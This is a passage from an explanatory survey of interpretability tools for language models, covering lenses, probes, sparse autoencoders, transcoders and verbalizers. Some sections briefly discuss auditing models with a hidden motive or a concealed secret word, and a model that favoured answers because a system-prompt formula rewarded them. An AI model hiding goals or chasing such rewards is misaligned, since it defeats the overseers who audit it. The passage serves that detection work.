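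The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. The team read both of those sets at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little, so a lens that predicts that token was unlikely to do well. Swapping or ablating the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the model's output more than doing the same with the other lenses' directions.

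The order reversed when the team measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the best of the three for finding how early a model's final answer becomes predictable, but the worst for finding the intermediate steps that lead to it.

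The Jacobian lens's developers designed this comparison around the lens's intended purpose, so it is unsurprising that their lens won. But one scoring rule counted recovery at any layer, which helped the logit lens because it could miss a concept in the middle layers and still get credit for finding it later. Nanda suspects that the scores therefore understate the Jacobian lens's practical advantage.

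The lenses differ most in the middle of the network:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Logit lens plus a fixed bias | Noise |
| About 38–58% | Mostly noise | Mostly the eventual output | Begins to recover intermediate concepts |
| About 62–92% | Increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens | Mostly the eventual output | Recovers intermediate concepts |
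| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, so nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes from the bias bₖ, which raises and lowers the same tokens for every input. The tuned lens predicts the output better at these layers, but the improvement gives no information about the particular activation.

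### What the lists leave out

A lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The lens also lists tokens without structure, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all rank near the top with no sign of how the model relates them.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the Jacobian lens to phrases. Its Concept Lens takes tokens from the Jacobian lens's list as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt as context. It then places each phrase in a fixed, unrelated text and records the activations that follow. It uses these activations to derive a direction for the phrase, then compares that direction with the activation under study. In one example, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, and the Concept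 Lens ranked "black hole" first.

The team tested this on five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, with 2,400 prompts that each hinted at a phrase without stating it. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6 percent of the prompts, compared with 21.7 percent for an earlier method from Anthropic that needs a list of concepts in advance. Replacing the Jacobian lens with the newer R-lens raised the figure to 54.5 percent. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and lens.

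Unlike the simpler lenses, the Concept Lens can produce a plausible concept from the prompt alone, because the model receives the original prompt when it generates candidate phrases. The comparison with the activation has to filter out those guesses, so the evidence for a reading comes from that step.

Information can also be in the stream without appearing in any lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, yet the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at many positions in the same passages. Reconstructing an activation from a few of the lens's directions never captured more than 10 percent of its variance. The model may therefore still be using information about something worrying when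 the word for it is missing from the lens's list.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could output as words, or contain something that the lens fails to read. Yan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the lens causes at least some of the noise. They found that replacing the remaining layers with a single linear map produces the largest errors in the early layers, where the most layers remain.

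### What averaging hides

The average Jacobian is the same for every prompt, but the later layers may treat the same activation differently in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average of matrices need not resemble any of the matrices averaged. They confirmed this in four open models by comparing how strongly the individual Jacobians and their average stretch vectors.

In the two-number example, suppose the later layers swap the coordinates in half of all contexts and leave them alone in the other half. Every entry of the average matrix is ½, so it turns h = (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5). "Orange" and "edly" now get equal scores, although in any given context one of them would score higher.

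Splitting h into 1.5 × (1, 1) and 0.5 × (1, −1) shows what the average loses. Swapping the coordinates leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so both kinds of context have the same effect on that part, and it survives averaging. The entire difference between "orange" and "edly" lies in the (1, −1) part. Swapping turns that part into its negative, so the effects of the two kinds of context cancel in the average.

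Ostrow and colleagues make this exact. For a direction v of length 1, the strength with which the average Jacobian passes it on is a product of three terms:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final stream. The term ρ_τ measures how well the effects at different later positions agree, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the example, ρ_c is 1 for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for the direction (1, −1).

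The lens thus favours content with a large and steady effect, such as the topic of a document, over content whose effect changes from word to word, such as the part of speech. It is also likely to do badly when a prompt changes a concept's usual effect, as in Ostrow and colleagues' example of telling a model that "today is opposite day". In four open models, the directions that the Jacobian lens favours were more consistent across positions and contexts than random ones. This supports their account of what the lens selects, but does not show that the model's most important computations use those directions.

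Averaging over positions adds noise as well. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, with gains on five of the six tasks that Anthropic had used. When they kept only 1 percent of pairs, it fell to 16.5. A higher count means the concept appears in more places, which makes it easier to notice, but doesn't necessarily mean it appears in more prompts.

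Ostrow and colleagues instead suggest a family of lenses that give different weights to effects at different distances, to pick up content that changes quickly from token to token. So far they have shown this selectivity only in a toy task.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, to repeat Anthropic's experiments. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 prompts and built new test sets suited to the model's abilities.

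| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high; Nanda counts it as a success |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Multi-step facts | Doubtful |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

For multi-step facts, swapping in the direction for a new answer always worked at least as well as swapping in the direction for a new intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs like "France" and "Paris" have closely related directions. The failures in poetry and arithmetic might come from mistakes in the replication or from a less capable model. He concludes that the core claims replicate. That seems fair for the claim that the lens can find unstated intermediate concepts in an unrelated model, but the two failures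 make it unclear how many kinds of task the lens works on.

Nanda's team also found that after lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The Chinese tokens were common in ambiguous sentences and rarer in Wikipedia articles. What a single-token lens can find depends partly on how the model's tokenizer divides text. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these Chinese phrases, and Nanda suspects that English-centred models represent something similar that such a lens cannot show.

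*J-Space* includes a smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the result agrees in direction with Anthropic's comparison.

A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports the opposite result for two small models from 2019. Its author, a self-described beginner, used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to rank the model's own next token. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The replication is less of a failure than the title suggests, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. The post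 did not test for intermediate concepts.

The second test, on the tokens one to five places ahead, is more relevant because the Jacobian lens takes later output into account. It did worse on this test too, and in the larger model the gap widened with distance. Still, a map that averages over all later positions would not necessarily predict any particular one well. GPT-2 may also be a poor test case, since the logit lens works unusually well on it.

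In the post, keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers, but it was giving the same few common tokens, such as commas and spaces, for every prompt. A lens can rank well by naming frequent tokens, so a good score means little until someone checks which tokens it gives.

### Fitting a lens to another model

All three lenses leave the model frozen and need no labels, but they require access to the model's weights and activations. People who can use a model only through a chat window or an API therefore cannot apply them.

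| Lens | What one has to fit | What the fitting takes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Nothing beyond the model's own final normalisation and unembedding |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant vector for each layer | Text, and training against the model's next-token probabilities |
| Jacobian lens | A matrix for each layer | Ten to a thousand short texts, and many backward passes |

A backward pass calculates derivatives. Training uses them to update weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per text for every number in the stream, so ten texts and a stream 5,000 numbers wide take 50,000 passes, which can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens beat the other two when fitted on as few as ten texts, and that more texts improved it only modestly. Once the lens is fitted, applying it takes one matrix multiplication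 per layer.

Nanda's team also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. Fitting it on four texts took about an hour on eight H200 processors, and the lens did reasonably well on a quick evaluation. For larger models, Nanda expects the main difficulty to be running the backward pass at all. Anthropic has published its code, and the Hugging Face page *jacobian lens* has ready-made lenses for specific open models.

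A Jacobian lens depends on the weights of all the layers after the one it reads, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should at least test the old lens again. Nanda recommends checking any newly fitted lens on prompts with known intermediate concepts, and reading some of the token lists as well as the scores. The model must be able to answer these prompts without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise the intermediate concept may never form, and even a good lens would seem to fail.

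## Training a separate tool to decode recorded activations

A lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. To get other kinds of output, researchers can run the frozen model on a large amount of text, record its activations at some layer, and train a separate tool on them.

The tools range in size from thousands of parameters to billions. For Qwen3-8B, an open model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and answers one yes-or-no question. A sparse autoencoder for one layer has over 500 million parameters and breaks an activation into features that nobody had to name in advance. A verbalizer is a second language model with about 8 billion parameters, and it produces sentences. The more a tool can express, the harder it is to tell whether its output came from the activation or from the tool itself.

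### Linear probes

To build a probe, researchers choose a property, such as whether the user is a native speaker of Russian, and collect texts that they can label yes or no. They run the model on each text, record an activation h, and fit a direction w and a constant b:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training lowers the average of −log p over the texts labelled yes and of −log(1 − p) over the texts labelled no.

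For a stream of two numbers, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. The activation (1.8, 2.4) has a score of 1.08 + 1.92 − 2 = 1, which gives a probability of 73 percent. The activation (2, 0) has a score of −0.8, which gives 31 percent.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers placed in a network's hidden layers. They add that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it. A probe can also learn something other than what its labels are meant to mark. For example, if a probe is trained to identify Russian speakers and most of their texts are about Russia, it may learn to detect the topic instead. It will then seem accurate until it is tested on other topics, such as a Russian speaker's question about cooking.

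Researchers must also decide what a probe should detect before they train it. A probe for the user's native language could have confirmed what Anthropic's auditors suspected about Opus 4.6, but only after they had begun to suspect it.

### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder needs recorded activations but no labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the notation used here, the standard form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out is:

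encoder: f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. The function φ sets negative and small values to zero. Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which counts the features with non-zero strength. λ sets how much an extra active feature must reduce the reconstruction loss to be worth including.

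Suppose that a sparse autoencoder for a two-number stream has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) is 3 units of the third feature. It is also 1.8 units of the first plus 2.4 units of the second, and various mixtures of all three would do as well:

| Units of (1, 0) | Units of (0, 1) | Units of (0.6, 0.8) | Reconstruction loss | Active features | Sum of strengths |
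|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.6 |

All three rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction loss is the same. The sparsity penalty is λ for the single feature, 2λ for the pair and 3λ for the mixture, so the single feature has the lowest total loss.

A trained encoder makes this choice in one step. If its rows match the feature directions, as they do at the start of training in Gemma Scope 2, it computes the dot products 1.8, 2.4 and 3. A TopK rule keeps only the k largest strengths, so with k = 1 it keeps only the 3. JumpReLU, the rule that McDougall and colleagues mostly use, learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. Early sparse autoencoders instead had an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. This penalty also selects the single feature here,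 but it shrinks that feature's strength. With λ = 0.4, the total loss is lowest at 2.8 units instead of 3.

The activation doesn't show that the single feature is the right answer. Suppose the first direction represents Russian, the second medicine, and the third Russian medical writing. The model might treat the combination as one concept, or it might treat language and subject separately, with some later layers using only the language and others only the subject. In both cases, the activation is (1.8, 2.4) and the sparse autoencoder returns "Russian medical writing".

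The preference for few features is therefore an assumption of the tool, and a reasonable one if any one text involves only a small part of what a model knows about. It can go wrong when two independent features often occur together, because the autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning a direction for the pair. Researchers have seen this in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem for real ones.

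Some evidence suggests that the features are more than an accident of training. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) reason that if a model has a stock of basic features, larger sparse autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector instead of continuing it. Many features of the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, and autoencoders trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. This contradicts a widespread view that features are unstable and split into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows. But the results only show that the method keeps finding the same directions, not that the model uses them.

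The same theory predicts that rare features come last. This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found in the test with the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5. Their sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits of the model, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them. They had trained it on generic text, where the motive would hardly ever come up.

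Training yields only numbered directions, so someone also has to work out what each feature stands for. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes two ways of doing this. The first compares the features' average strengths on texts that have a property and texts that lack it. The second collects the passages on which a feature is strongest and has a language model summarise what they share. To test such a summary, McDougall and colleagues give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which passages activate the feature. Summaries of rarer features tend to do better on this test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that even a summary that passes may fail on different data.

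### Public collections for open models

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computation, so most researchers use ones that a developer has published. Two large collections cover recent open models:

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and release | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Alibaba, May 2026 |
| Models | Five Gemma 3 models, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
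| Layers | All | All |
| Place in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Features per autoencoder | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Features active at once | About 10 to 150 | At most 50 or 100 |
| Versions for chat models | For every model | For one model |

Gemma Scope 2 provides its widest autoencoders only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. For the two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen-Scope, the Qwen team trained autoencoders with up to 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. One full set of 36 autoencoders for Qwen3-8B has about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

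The last row of the table matters in practice because people mostly use chat models, which developers make by pretraining a base model on general text and then training it further to hold conversations. All but one of the models in Qwen-Scope are base models, so anyone studying a chat version has to check that the features still fit it. Work at Google DeepMind suggests that they often will. McDougall and colleagues adjusted the base models' autoencoders on replies that the chat models had written, and they cite earlier work in which most features survived such a change.

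In one example from the Qwen team, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on the faulty reply, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it while the model wrote a new reply, which came out in English. This is a single selected case, and suppressing a feature is a form of steering.

Neither collection comes with proof of its quality. A common check is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text, but McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable measure. They also say that every sparse autoencoder introduces some error and misses features that wider ones find. The largest open models are also much larger than any the collections cover. For example, Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to a Qwen3.5 model with about ten times as many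 parameters as the largest model in Qwen-Scope.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the stream at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder covers one part of that computation, the MLP. It takes an MLP's input and uses a sparse list of features to predict the MLP's output. Its loss compares this prediction with the real output.

The toy model with tokens A and B shows the difference. When the second coordinate exceeds 1, the model's MLP lowers the third by the excess. A transcoder with one feature can copy this exactly. Its encoder reads the direction (0, 1, 0) with a constant of −1, and its decoder writes (0, 0, −1). When attention puts a 2 in the second coordinate, the feature has a strength of 1 and lowers B's score by 1. These two steps show attention's indirect effect on B, which the sum of direct contributions left out.

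An attribution graph joins such steps across layers. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the score of the chosen token. If researchers hold the attention weights fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, which makes the edges much easier to calculate. They then prune the graph to the features that matter most for the token.

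Anthropic's graph of the rigged tool result used sparse autoencoder features instead, such as one for numbers ending in 91 and one for numbers ending in 92. Each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. A graph built with fixed attention weights also cannot explain why the model attended where it did.

A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs smaller. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as one feature instead of ten. The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, and Gemma Scope 2 offers them only for its two smallest models. Single-layer transcoders are easier to find. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used a public set for the Qwen3 family, with 163,840 features in each transcoder.

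Researchers can also link sparse autoencoder features along the stream without modelling attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this for three image models. In blind ratings, people found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer, and the researchers labelled 6,600 features by hand. For each image, they traced the decision back layer by layer, keeping the features with the most influence on those already selected. The resulting circuits accounted for 82 to 94 percent of the models' scores on average, compared with 27 to 30 percent for circuits of random features. The researchers simplified the circuits by averaging each feature over the whole image, so the circuits do not show how information moved between parts of the image.

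Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire doubt that any of these dictionaries are necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models and finds that their MLP neurons have concise descriptions and respond predictably. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

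This argument is stronger against transcoders than against sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the single neuron a natural unit to study. The stream has no neurons, and its coordinates are largely arbitrary. If Goodfire is right, researchers might still do better to interpret the stream through the neurons that write to it, but they would need a way to combine thousands of small contributions.

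### Describing an activation in sentences

A language model can describe an activation in any words, while a sparse autoencoder can express it only as a list of its own features. The first attempts to use language models as interpreters required no training. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) describe Patchscopes, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, they recorded the activation at "Wales" in a prompt about Diana, Princess of Wales. They then gave the model a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", followed by a placeholder. They put the activation in the placeholder's position and had the model write the missing description. In their examples, the first half of the model's layers was usually enough to identify who or what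 a name referred to.

Patchscopes beat linear probes in the early layers on seven of eight tasks, but the probes did better in some later layers on four tasks. Patchscopes needs no labels, but it relies on the model to interpret an activation placed where a token would normally go.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, train a model to describe activations in words. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training needs another way to judge descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reason that a good description should contain enough information to rebuild the activation, and they can measure how accurately it is rebuilt.

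They use three copies of the model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor R, reads only the description. It keeps just the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned linear map with a constant turns its last activation into a copy of h. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the map is necessary because the reconstructor has read a description inside a prompt, so its own activation is not the one it has to produce. The loss is the average squared error over activations and descriptions:

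L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

To make results comparable between models, the team reports the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of the squared error from always guessing the average. The team first scales every activation to length 1, so differences in length don't affect the score.

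Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation as a token. The researchers cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This raised the variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4.

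Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without access to the activations. The warm start therefore trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses about what an activation might contain. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the summaries' style, short paragraphs on separate topics, through the rest of training.

In the next stage, the team trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for small reconstruction errors, because the error cannot be backpropagated through a written description. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by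 ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable.

The variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of this stage. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be in plain English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text, yet the reconstructor kept improving. To check the final versions for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, individual statements in the descriptions are often false.

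### When better reconstruction stops helping

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate these tools by variance explained, the same quantity that training improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders that explain more variance also produce more useful descriptions. They trained twelve autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, using four recipes, and tracked their performance on several tasks.

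Performance on every task improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had just solved without writing out any steps, and less useful for dating a passage from an old book. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer was replacing this information with details that helped reconstruction more. In the extreme case, a verbalizer could score well by copying the text that produced the activation. Anthropic's descriptions can't copy a whole text, because the texts are longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions, but they sometimes quote whole sentences.

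In the same experiments, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model did better with descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself, for almost every wording of the question and on two similar tasks. The activations seem to contain information that the model does not give when asked. Some of the improvement may come from the verbalizer, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B that could make its own inferences.

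An activation from a single layer also leaves out information. For some models trained to keep a word secret, the verbalizer recovered the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it had trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that receives the activations of 28 layers at once, and it recovered these words more often. Similarly, when Anthropic studied Haiku 3.5, the output of a verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive, while the output of one for a layer two thirds of the way through did not.

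### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can change a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

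The team edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. The team took the difference Δ between them and added it to the stream at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", about equally often. The edit worked roughly half the time, and some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

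Using the difference between two reconstructions makes the test easier to pass, because errors shared by both cancel out. When the team replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement in Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse", but there the team had trained the tool on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description in Opus 4.6 evidently captured something that affects the rhyme, though perhaps not all of it, or not at the best layer.

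Another possible explanation is that the added vector makes the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token and added the resulting vector there. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit had not promoted any particular number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in Anthropic's public API. The result therefore needs repeating in a setting where the behaviour is more reliable.

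### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that contains a few placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, they add one recorded activation v to the oracle's own stream h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

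The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a system prompt that the oracle cannot read, with correct answers that follow from the prompt. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks. In the rest, the oracle must identify the tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded, which requires no labelling because the answers are already in the text.

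| | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An activation | One or more activations and a question |
| Output | A description | An answer |
| What training rewards | Rebuilding the activation | Matching the known answer |
| Models to train | Two | One, by LoRA |
| Labels | None, but summaries for the warm start | Questions with known answers |

Oracles take much less compute to train than natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 processor-hours to train one for a model with 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning for the autoencoder of Gemma-3-27B, a model less than half that size, took about 576 processor-hours.

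An oracle is also more convenient for someone who knows what to ask, since a free description may omit the property of interest. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, and these are mostly about the text. When they ask it what a model believes or intends, they rely on what it learned from easier questions.

An oracle can also guess the answer from the question alone, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note of asking whether the model represents the user as Russian. A verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence that the model does. In their tests, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. In a test case about bypassing electronic locks, they asked one oracle why the model had answered as it did, and it confidently invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. The researchers had trained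 the oracles on a narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also notes that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. Its answer would be correct but would add nothing to what a person could learn from the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to any tool that describes activations in words.

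A decoder tested on a model with a secret cannot copy the answer from the text, because the text does not contain it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of trials, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. It had trained only on activations from the original model, which was later fine-tuned to hold the secrets.

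Natural language autoencoders also carry over to fine-tuned models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied existing verbalizers to twelve fine-tuned models with secret words, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that lightly fine-tuning the model reduces the variance explained only slightly. An auditor who receives a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model can therefore often start with a tool built for the original. Unlike McCann's, none of these experiments involved a model pretrained from scratch.

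## The case for training models to be readable

Lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers all start from a model trained only to predict well. Critics of post-hoc interpretability think this training makes models hard to interpret and that no tool applied afterwards can reliably make up for it, so they would change the training instead.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, set out this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). One of her main examples was COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret.

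When nobody can follow a model, people often build a second, simpler model that imitates it and present this as the explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original in every case, we could use it instead of the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

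An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race as an input and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in this kind of data. A model that uses race can therefore imitate one that uses only age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could not show whether COMPAS uses race.

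Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can read in the first place. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in which each input already means something. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped more because it exposed mistakes in the data, which the team could then fix.

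Not all of this applies to language models. A lens or a probe isn't meant to replace the model, so it can be incomplete without being wrong. The COMPAS example does apply, because a tool may predict a model's behaviour from something the model doesn't use. Rudin's evidence about accuracy applies least, because a language model receives tokens instead of variables like age and criminal history, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate good prose. Before anyone could train a readable network with billions of weights, someone had to define what "readable" could mean for one.

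### Structure that training does not reward

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 report from the company Guide Labs (August version: Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), argues that ordinary training adjusts the weights only to reduce prediction error. Such training doesn't reward representations that split into meaningful parts unless they also improve the predictions. Post-hoc tools try to recover these parts on the assumption that they exist, but according to the June report "they were never created".

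Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he describes a test of fifteen methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier responds to. The highlighted regions still looked plausible after researchers ruined the classifier by replacing its last layer with random weights, so an explanation can evidently look convincing even when the model no longer works.

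Training produces some structure that nobody asked for, such as the attention heads that copy earlier text, so "never created" is too strong. Madsen and colleagues concede that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle. They argue more convincingly that nothing guarantees it will, so a user needs further evidence to tell a true explanation from a plausible one.

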